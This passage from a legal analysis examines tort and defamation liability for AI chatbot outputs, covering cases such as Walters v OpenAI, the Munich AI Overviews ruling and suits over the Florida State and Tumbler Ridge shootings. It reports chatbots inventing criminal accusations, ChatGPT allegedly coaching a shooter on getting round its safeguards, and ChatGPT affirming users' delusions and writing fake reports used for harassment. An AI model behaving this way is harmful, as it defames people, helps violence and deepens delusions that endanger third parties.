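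Whether repetition is "reasonably to be expected" therefore depends mostly on how tempting the statement is to repeat, who hears it and how easily they can pass it on. People are much more likely to repeat a story about a criminal conviction than a wrong postcode. Reporters do not follow a chatbot's statements, but a deployer that puts a "share" button under every answer invites users to pass them on. If a user posts the false story about a local doctor's conviction and a news site copies it, a reasonable developer would have expected both steps. If the news site adds that the doctor is now in prison, that falsehood is the site's own, and the developer should not be liable for the extra harm.

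### Careless information and lost money

Cardozo wrote the leading American judgment on careless information in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). Accountants had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to banks and other lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one and lost its money. The loss was foreseeable, but Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for carelessness, though they could be liable for fraud. He reasoned that liability for carelessness would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

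Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second)* is slightly more generous. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to a limited group of people if it intends to guide them, or knows the recipient intends to, and they rely on the information in the transaction it was meant for or a similar one. The House of Lords reached a similar position in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over after reading audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million instead of a loss. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but they owed Caparo no duty as a buyer because the purpose of the audit was to help existing shareholders supervise the company.

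The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Rosenblum v Adler* (1983) that auditors owed a duty to everyone who could foreseeably receive the accounts from the company and rely on them for proper business purposes. The state legislature reversed the rule in 1995.

The bank customer's cousin, who bought shares after reading the assistant's wrong figure for a company's debts, will probably lose under any of these rules except New Jersey's, even though customers often forward such answers to relatives. The customer has a better claim, because a chatbot writes its answer for one person, who has often just explained what they want it for. That makes the customer look much more like an adviser's client than like a reader of an accountant's report, which goes to whoever gets hold of it.

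Suppose the customer had typed, "My cousin wants to buy these shares tomorrow." If an employee had read that and answered, the bank would have known about the cousin and the purchase, and section 552 might apply. But only the software received the message, and courts have not settled whether a chat log counts as the bank's knowledge. It probably should, because a bank that presents the assistant's answers as its own has little reason to deny knowing what the assistant was told.

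### Why lost money is treated differently

Cardozo worried about how many people could be harmed. An exploding boiler injures people near it, but a false balance sheet can mislead any number of readers, because reading a document doesn't use it up. Money lost through bad information also often goes to somebody else. When the cousin overpays for shares, the seller gains, but nobody gains from the damage to the cleaner's lungs. Investors can also usually buy their own advice or stay out of the deal.

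Copying weakens the argument about numbers, because a wrong answer about bleach can now reach as many people as a balance sheet. The other two reasons still justify treating injury differently from lost money. They do not explain why someone who loses a house deposit by relying on a chatbot should be treated like a company planning a takeover, and an English or American judge may well be tempted to distinguish them.

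### Careless information and physical injury

Under Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to a recipient who reasonably acts on it. They are also liable for physical harm to third persons whom they "should expect to be put in peril" by the recipient's action, even if those third persons never saw the information.

In *Randi W. v Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several California school districts wrote glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired the man, who allegedly assaulted a 13-year-old pupil there. The California Supreme Court allowed the pupil to sue the districts. In a comparable English case, *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly and it crashed. The Court of Appeal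 held that the inspector owed a duty of care to the injured passenger.

American courts have been much more lenient with publishers. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and rejected the argument that the book's contents were a defective product. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia. A retailer whose own assistant composes the answer is more like the book's author, who was not a defendant in that appeal.

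The *Restatement* rules give roughly these results for the cleaning example. The last row assumes that the mixture was useless but hurt nobody.

| Claimant | Loss | Claim against the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer | Injured lungs | Strong, because the customer asked and acted on the answer |
| A child in the customer's home | Injured lungs | Strong, because the gas would obviously endanger others in the house |
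| The cleaner | Injured lungs | Arguable, if the retailer should have expected the tip to spread |
| The cleaning firm | A lost client, because the mixture cleans badly | Weak, because the retailer never meant to guide this firm |

The cleaner's claim fits section 311 a little awkwardly, because the retailer gave its answer to the customer, and the customer did not mix the cleaner's chemicals. The cleaner would have to argue that the customer relied on the answer by posting the tip, and that the post put readers in peril. This is a slight stretch, since people constantly share household tips and a shop that answers questions about cleaning should know that. The cleaner could also claim in ordinary negligence, but would face the same difficulties over duty and scope of liability as any stranger. The firm relied on the same sentence, through the same chain of copies, but it could not also claim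 in ordinary negligence because it lost only money.

### Whose words an AI answer is

Most of the lawsuits so far concern harm to reputation. A court needs to know whose statement a false answer was before it asks how far the answer spread.

In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled in a case against the operator of a website that automatically turns notices from public registers into company profiles. The software had assigned a notice to the wrong business and published a statement that the business would soon be struck off for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that no human had been involved. The court still held the operator directly responsible, because it had chosen to use software to produce and publish the profiles.

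Munich Regional Court I (2026) examined the point more closely in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing business. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

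Google argued that it had merely displayed other people's information and, like any search engine, had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the overview evaluated and reworded what the system had found and included accusations that none of the linked pages made. They reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate every website it lists, but Google can check its own summary against its sources. They also noted that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since the websites had not made the accusations.

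The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban a claim that the publisher sold subscriptions unethically, because neither overview contained it, and Google was not liable for conclusions that readers drew themselves. Foo (2026) reported in June, in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, that Google would appeal. The ruling was not yet final, according to Connor.

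The same reasoning applies to businesses that run chatbots on their own sites. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* describes a German ruling of May 2026 on a company whose chatbot made false claims about medical specialist titles. The company said it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but the court ruled against it under unfair competition law.

None of these rulings required the company to have foreseen the particular falsehood. In the Kiel and Munich cases, the claimants mainly wanted the statements stopped, and a German claimant does not have to prove fault to get an injunction, though a claim for damages would be harder.

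### Whether anyone believed it

American defamation claimants must show that the statement reached someone else and conveyed a factual meaning, and the first widely reported case failed on this requirement. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the foundation, had embezzled from it. Riehl never published the accusation, and according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he knew that ChatGPT makes things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

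In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The court also found that Walters had admitted suffering no actual damage and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters objected to giving disclaimers so much weight, and compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits to not knowing whether a story is true. The comparison is a good one, because that admission has never protected a gossip from liability. But it fits Walters's own case poorly, because Riehl, the only person who received the answer, did not believe it.

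The solar installer Wolf River Electric has much better facts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a deceptive-sales lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general. No government had ever sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who pulled out of a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had denied the story. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and has since estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court,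 and did not address whether Google is liable.

Google has nevertheless argued in other cases that its warnings prevent readers from taking the answers as fact. In *Keene v Google*, an Illinois case, it told the court that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). The Munich judges' answer to this argument was that an overview contains a complete statement that readers can understand without clicking on anything, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone knew they had to check every link. It is also hard for a company to argue that nobody would rely on a summary it advertises as a way to save time.

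The argument might still succeed where the answer itself looks doubtful. ABA Journal reports expert evidence in *Walters* that the exchange contained contradictions and other red flags, in addition to the general warnings. A short paragraph at the top of a results page contains no such clues.

### What the company knew

Walters also argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would invent things about people. The judge replied that knowing it can make a mistake does not make a publisher negligent. Otherwise, no developer could run a language model, however careful. Even if a known error rate makes harm foreseeable, the claimant must still identify a missed precaution, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert said that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and nobody contradicted this. A claimant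 with test results and a workable safeguard would be in a stronger position. Goldman's blog adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts use to judge it.

A public figure suing for defamation has to prove more than carelessness. Under *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the defendant must have known that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it does not require spite. When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. Nobody at an AI company reads most answers before users do, so the most promising evidence is a complaint that the company received and ignored.

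Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google over statements by its AI and is relying on his earlier complaints. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements the AI made between August and October 2025, including that Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says he first complained publicly in December 2023, when a Google employee tried to help and failed, and that Google's lawyers received two written notices shortly before the 22 statements appeared. Adams, a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. The record did not include Google's disclaimers, and the notices might turn out to have identified the same falsehoods.

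This was easy to satisfy because Delaware requires a complaint to describe only a possible claim, even if it is not a probable one. Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. Google's AI was the source of both the allegation that 2,843,917 people received false statements and an "admission" that Google had designed it to be biased against him. Adams accepted both for now, given how little the court knew about the system. But a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to such a count, and enough leading questions will make it produce almost any admission. Two people who asked Starbuck about what they had read would probably be more useful as witnesses, if he can find them, and Delaware law does not require either of them to have believed it.

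James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired a television series, complained to Google in May 2025 that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google privately apologised, but that another overview repeated the claim in June 2026. He also alleges that later overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". A judge allowed part of the claim to proceed in September 2026. Keene amended his complaint in October, and he too must prove actual malice.

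A newspaper that receives a complaint can take down the article, but a developer has to stop a system from repeating a false claim that it may word differently every time, and possibly from making new false claims about the same person. Rewordings of the same claim are foreseeable after a complaint, but a complaint about a life sentence does not give Google reason to expect that its system will invent a gun business a year later. Courts should ask what a reasonable company would have done after the complaint. It could, for example, have compared any statement about Keene's criminal record with the cited source before displaying it. If courts demand much more than that, companies may stop their systems from discussing anyone who complains, including people who complain about true statements.

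### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 bars treating an online service or its user as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing the information. The operator of an AI search tool therefore has a reasonable defence if the tool quotes a defamatory sentence from someone's blog, but if the tool invents the sentence, no other provider wrote it. The operator could argue that the user's question or the training data supplied the information, but that is not very convincing if the falsehood appears in neither.

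The facts that mattered in Munich would therefore matter in America too. Wolf River alleges that the sources Google cited did not contain the accusation. If that is true, Section 230 should give Google little protection. Google did not rely on Section 230 in the motion that Adams decided, and it accepted for the purposes of that motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

Section 230 protects people who repost what others have written online. In *Barrett v Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who posted somebody else's defamatory article in an online discussion group was immune as a "user". So an American who pastes a chatbot's false story about a doctor into a forum will probably not be liable, and neither will the forum. The doctor's only realistic defendant is the company whose system wrote the story. Whether that company is liable for the copies as well as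 the original answer depends on section 576.

The First Amendment imposes the actual malice rule and also requires private individuals to prove at least negligence in most cases of public interest. How much protection an AI system's output deserves as speech is far less clear. The Munich court, applying German free-speech rules, gave Google's interest less weight because the accusations were produced by an algorithm and did not express anyone's belief. In the United States, the absence of a human speaker may instead help the defendant, because the claimant has to prove a guilty state of mind that no person had. Wolf River is in a stronger position partly because, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, it does not appear to be a public figure.

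Plaintiffs who sue over physical injury face both defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 is not limited to defamation, so it will usually protect a service that only hosts a user's post about mixing bleach and acid. In the mushroom case, the court refused to make publishers check the accuracy of their books, partly because of the First Amendment. A developer will certainly cite that decision, but it has a weaker claim to the sympathy courts feel for publishers if its own system made up the advice.

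### When another AI system repeats the output

People use some judgement about what they repeat. Bryce chose to pass on the story about Ward, and an editor can decide that a rumour is too flimsy to print. A program that collects web pages by the million doesn't make that choice for each page, so its repetition is in one respect easier to foresee. A developer that gathers its own training data from the web has reason to expect that other companies will collect pages containing its outputs. This reasoning doesn't apply to private conversations unless somebody posts them.

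Whether the cleaner can prove where the bad advice came from depends on how the second system uses the copy. The cleaning firm's agent retrieved a particular page and followed it, which should leave a record connecting the cleaner's instructions to the website. If a developer had instead trained a new model on the page, the tip would have been mixed with billions of other sentences, and the cleaner might never be able to prove that it caused the new model's bad advice.

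An invented detail can help show where a false claim came from, just as fictitious streets once helped mapmakers catch copyists. If two systems attribute the same non-existent conviction to a doctor, in the same town and year, the second probably got it from the first or from someone who copied it. But similar systems can also make the same mistake independently, and falsehoods can spread in less obvious ways. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck had previously sued Meta, in a case he later dropped, because its chatbot falsely said that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A few months after he filed that suit, Google's AI was making the same false claim. The opinion does not explain why. The system may have picked up the accusation from news reports about the Meta lawsuit, which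 had to repeat it to say that it was untrue.

If that happened, Meta could argue that it should not pay for Google's version, because the reports included a denial that Google's system left out. The Munich ruling supports dividing liability this way. When a second system combines its sources into a new accusation, its operator is responsible and the sources' writers are not. When it repeats the original falsehood faithfully, both companies can be liable if the first should have expected the copying. Much paraphrase falls between these two cases, and the court will have to decide whether the sting is still the same.

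### Warnings that copying removes

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case on negligent misstatement, an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank carelessly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a bank giving such a reference could owe a duty of care, but the agency lost its claim because this bank had written that it gave its opinion "without responsibility".

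The warning in *Walters* worked because it came with the output. OpenAI's terms of service tell users not to treat outputs as a sole source of truth, as AEI reports, and AI products often show a shorter reminder near the answer. When a user copies the answer into an email, neither warning goes with it. The recipient sees a confidently worded paragraph and may not know that an AI system wrote it. The reasoning in *Walters* depended on what a reader in Riehl's position knew, so it should not protect a developer when readers had no warning.

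Section 576 makes a publisher liable for the repetition of a defamatory statement, but this may leave a gap. If the first reader saw the warnings and did not believe the answer, a Georgia court might hold that the developer never published anything defamatory and so is not liable when that reader reposts the answer without the warnings. If Section 230 also protects the reader, the doctor has no one to sue. A court could avoid this by treating the repost as a further publication for which the developer is responsible, since it is entirely predictable that copying an answer will lose a warning at the bottom of the window. English law already allows a claimant to sue the original publisher separately for a foreseeable republication.

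A business in England cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A warning still counts as a precaution if it makes an accident less likely, and it works best inside the answer. The customer's post, the website's reprint and the agent's summary would probably all have included "Never mix bleach with an acid, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas", and even part of that warning might have kept the cleaner from following the rest of the answer.

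## Harm that a user does to someone else

Unlike the people who copied the bleach tip, some users mean harm. They may ask a chatbot to help them plan an attack or write lies to send to a former partner's employer. Lawyers call such a user's conduct an intervening act because it comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. An intervening act can end even a careless defendant's liability. When it does, American courts call it a "superseding cause", and English courts say that it has broken the chain of causation.

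Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted the suits over injuries to ChatGPT's users and the people around them. Most concern one school shooting in Canada. The claimants in those suits, and in the other cases below, are suing over what somebody else did after talking to ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI owed any of these claimants a duty.

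### When a later act ends liability

Courts once held that a free and deliberate act by someone else nearly always ended a defendant's liability for the harm that followed. In *Watson v Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co* (1910), a railway tank car derailed in Louisville and spilled gasoline. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr was careless but not if he acted maliciously, because the railroad had no reason to expect a crime.

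This rule works poorly for precautions that exist only because other people commit crimes. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The court held the decorator liable for the loss. If a thief's free choice always broke the chain of causation, nobody could be liable for a theft that happened because they left a door unlocked.

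The *Restatement (Third)* follows the same reasoning. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's wrongdoing. Section 34 applies the risk standard to harm that an intervening act helped to cause, so a defendant can still be liable for a murder if the danger of violence was the reason the defendant should have acted differently.

English law reached a similar position in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Seven young offenders escaped at night from an island in Poole Harbour, took a yacht and ran it into another one. The second yacht's owner alleged that the three officers in charge had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the owner a duty, even though the boys had chosen to do the damage. Lord Reid required such an act to be "very likely to happen", not just foreseeable. The boys' act met that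 test because they needed a boat to leave the island. Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to people whose property the boys were likely to steal or damage while getting away. On that view, if one of the boys had burgled a house in another city a month later, he alone would have been responsible.

The defendant's knowledge can decide such a case. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland that a retail company had bought to demolish, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable. Empty buildings are well known to attract vandals, but nobody had told the company about earlier attempts to start fires there.

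### Helping a user and failing to stop one

Intervening acts matter only if the defendant had a duty, and people ordinarily have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else, even when they clearly see the danger. So proving that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack would not by itself win a case about its failure to call the police.

A claimant can overcome the rule that people have no duty to control others by showing that the defendant made the danger worse. In *Weirum v RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him in separate cars forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court answered that this rule protects people who merely fail to step in, whereas the station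 had created the danger with its broadcast.

Otherwise the claimant must show a special relationship between the defendant and either the dangerous person or the victim. The leading case is *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a Berkeley student hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

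The same court limited the duty four years later in *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender in the county's custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he got out, but did not name one. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, partly because such a general warning would have done little good. A California statute now limits the therapist's duty to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

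The suits against OpenAI combine both kinds of claim. The claim that ChatGPT helped a user harm someone resembles *Weirum*, and the question is whether the developer should have built better safeguards. The claim that OpenAI knew of the danger and told nobody resembles *Tarasoff*, and the claimant must explain why a software company owed strangers any protection.

### The Florida State University shooting

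On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*. Prosecutors say ChatGPT gave Ikner advice that helped him plan the attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that Ikner had been talking to the chatbot for months. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued OpenAI, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

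Joshi said in a statement that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had "happened before" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company also relies on free speech, but Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by 6 December 2026.

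OpenAI's argument is a good answer to the claim that it should have warned somebody, because if nobody at the company had read the conversations, it had no one to report. The argument is much weaker against the claim that ChatGPT should not have given the advice. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with violence has foreseen such requests. It does not need to know who will make them, just as the decorator in *Stansbie* was liable without knowing who the thief would be.

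Joshi could still lose. Like Walters, she has to identify a missed precaution, in her case one that would have caught these particular questions, some of which may have looked innocent on their own. She also has to show that the answers made a difference. If the gunman could have found the same facts in a minute with a search engine, the attack would probably have happened anyway. If the logs contain months of encouragement from the chatbot, that would have been harder to find elsewhere.

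### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that, according to the claimants, the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". She opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

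None of that is in serious dispute. OpenAI has admitted banning the account, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The dispute is about what its staff concluded. The claimants say that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. An earlier claim, described in Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, put the number of worried reviewers at 12. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI has said it decided the threat did not meet its threshold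 for notifying police.

In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That reply is true but superficial, because the judges in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient, and a licence is only rough evidence of such a relationship.

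A better objection for OpenAI is that it is not in a therapist's position. A therapist sees a few dozen patients, is trained to judge how dangerous they are, and can try to have one of them committed to hospital, whereas a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users whom it has never met. Lawfare has published an argument that the *Tarasoff* duty could extend to AI companies if courts limit it based on the relationship and the reliability of the information. On that approach, the employees' review would matter more than whether ChatGPT talked like a therapist, because the company was no longer dealing with an anonymous member of the public once trained staff had read the conversations and judged the user dangerous.

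*Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the families. If Van Rootselaar never said whom she might attack, a California court may rule against them, as the court in *Thompson* ruled against the five-year-old boy's family. The families can answer that they wanted a call to the police naming her, and that the police could then have visited her and looked for guns. But the county in *Thompson* could also have given the police a name, and it still won. The chat logs may show whether she mentioned the school.

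Causation is also uncertain. The families must show that a call to the police in June would probably have prevented the shooting in February, nearly eight months after the ban. The police in *Tarasoff* were warned about Poddar but released him, so a warning may not be enough to prevent an attack.

The claimants also accuse OpenAI of giving "substantial assistance and encouragement" to the attacker, Dupré reports. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting round its own safeguards. If that is right, the claimants may not need *Tarasoff*, because they could argue, as in *Weirum*, that OpenAI's own product increased the danger. Her second account matters because a ban that a user can evade by signing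 up again does little to stop the chatbot from helping her, and nothing to prevent what she might do without it.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December, but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives for now. She did not decide any of the questions above, but she described ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but his apology does not show that the company had a legal duty to do so.

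### How much suspicion is enough

OpenAI's best argument is that any service with enough users will have murderers among them. If knowing this made an attack foreseeable, every attack by someone who uses ChatGPT or a telephone would be foreseeable. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), where it held that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided and abetted an attack on an Istanbul nightclub merely because they knew that the Islamic State used their services. Aiding and abetting requires more than carelessness, but the same concern applies to a duty to warn.

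Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan to murder her husband. Reports like this add to a developer's general knowledge, but they don't help it identify which of its other users are dangerous.

The best argument for the Tumbler Ridge families is that flagging and banning an account gives a company a different sort of knowledge. It does, but an automated flag is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning a mass killing. An automated system flags 90% of them, along with one in every 10,000 harmless users. Staff then read the flagged conversations and dismiss 99% of the harmless users, but they also mistakenly dismiss 20% of the dangerous ones.

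- After the automated flag: 45 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 1 dangerous user in 1,100
- After staff review: 36 dangerous users and about 500 harmless ones, or about 1 in 15

Reporting everyone the system flags would send the police to 50,000 harmless people, and few courts would call a company careless for not doing that. After the review, the company would report about 14 harmless people for each dangerous one. Reporting is then clearly justified under Learned Hand's test, since a 1 in 15 chance of a massacre outweighs considerable inconvenience and embarrassment. The allegation about the employees is therefore the most important one in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The ban is weaker evidence of danger, because companies ban people for many reasons, including breaking rules about fiction or spam.

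Warnings can still do harm beyond the inconvenience of a police visit. Officers who arrive expecting a gunman may hurt somebody who is merely ill. People with violent thoughts may also stop telling anyone about them, which was one of the dissenting judge's objections in *Tarasoff*. These are reasons to set a high threshold for warning, and a company that sets one in advance and applies it honestly should get some credit. They do not help a company that gave no warning even though its own reviewers thought the threshold had been met.

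A duty based on what staff actually concluded also seems to reward a company that never checks its users' conversations, but requiring every company to read everyone's conversations would be worse. A developer that switched off its detection system would avoid knowing whom to report, but the same system also helps stop the chatbot from assisting violent users. In the next *Weirum*-type case, the developer would have to explain why it had removed an obvious safeguard.

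### Victims whom OpenAI could have identified

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that December. The bank relies on conversations posted to social media, in which it says ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking, according to Courthouse News. Soelberg's own estate alleges in a separate federal suit that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

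If that allegation is true, *Thompson* is no longer a problem, because Soelberg's mother was an identifiable victim. But neither allegation shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the conversations, so the case is mainly about what ChatGPT told Soelberg. The bank would argue that a chatbot that agrees with paranoid users will foreseeably agree with some who think a relative is plotting against them, and that some of those users will act on it. OpenAI can reply that most people with delusions never hurt anybody. That is a fair point about any one user, but it is weaker when a company has millions of users and its product may be making some of their delusions worse.

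OpenAI reportedly responded to the federal suit on procedural grounds, asking the court to dismiss it because it largely repeated the executor's (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Judge Seeborg refused to halt the case. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He did not rule on liability, but his reasoning is awkward for claimants like the bank, because evidence that OpenAI knew some users might kill themselves will not automatically prove that it should have expected one to kill somebody else.

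*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that Edelson PC filed in April for a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe, alleges that OpenAI knew about both the user and the victim. Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the belief and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". The complaint says he also used ChatGPT to write dozens of documents that looked like clinical reports on Doe, one of which gave her an integrity score of 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

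Doe alleges that on 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the user's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it apologised and restored the account. Around the end of the month he sent the company a link to one of the reports, which named Doe. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, gave his name and email address, described the stalking and asked the company to ban him permanently. Support staff replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. Threats to her safety followed in December and January. The police then arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

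Doe's main claim is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. It is unclear whether an online account counts as something one can entrust, but OpenAI could switch the account off at any moment, which gave it more control than an owner has over a borrowed car. Restoring the account was also an act by OpenAI, so Doe can argue that she does not need a special relationship.

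The August flag helps her less than it first appears to. Under the risk standard, the reason to keep out someone flagged for mass-casualty weapons is that they might try to kill many people. Harassing a former girlfriend with fake psychological reports is a different danger, although the later bomb threats are rather closer to the one flagged. Her complaint also alleges that the employee who restored the account had reviewed conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But her evidence for that title is a screenshot taken around 25 September, nearly a month after the review. She has not seen the chat logs, which may show that the conversation did not exist when the employee looked.

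Doe's own message in November does not have these weaknesses. It identified the user, the victim and the misuse, and OpenAI's rules already banned harassment and the scoring of individuals. After reading it, the company could hardly argue that further misuse of this kind was unforeseeable. It might still argue that it had no duty to act on a stranger's complaint, that complaints are sometimes malicious, or that he would have gone on threatening her without ChatGPT. That last argument is probably its best one about the voicemails and texts, which he could send without help, but its worst about the reports. Doe's losses are also mostly distress and damage to her reputation, which negligence law compensates less readily than physical injury.

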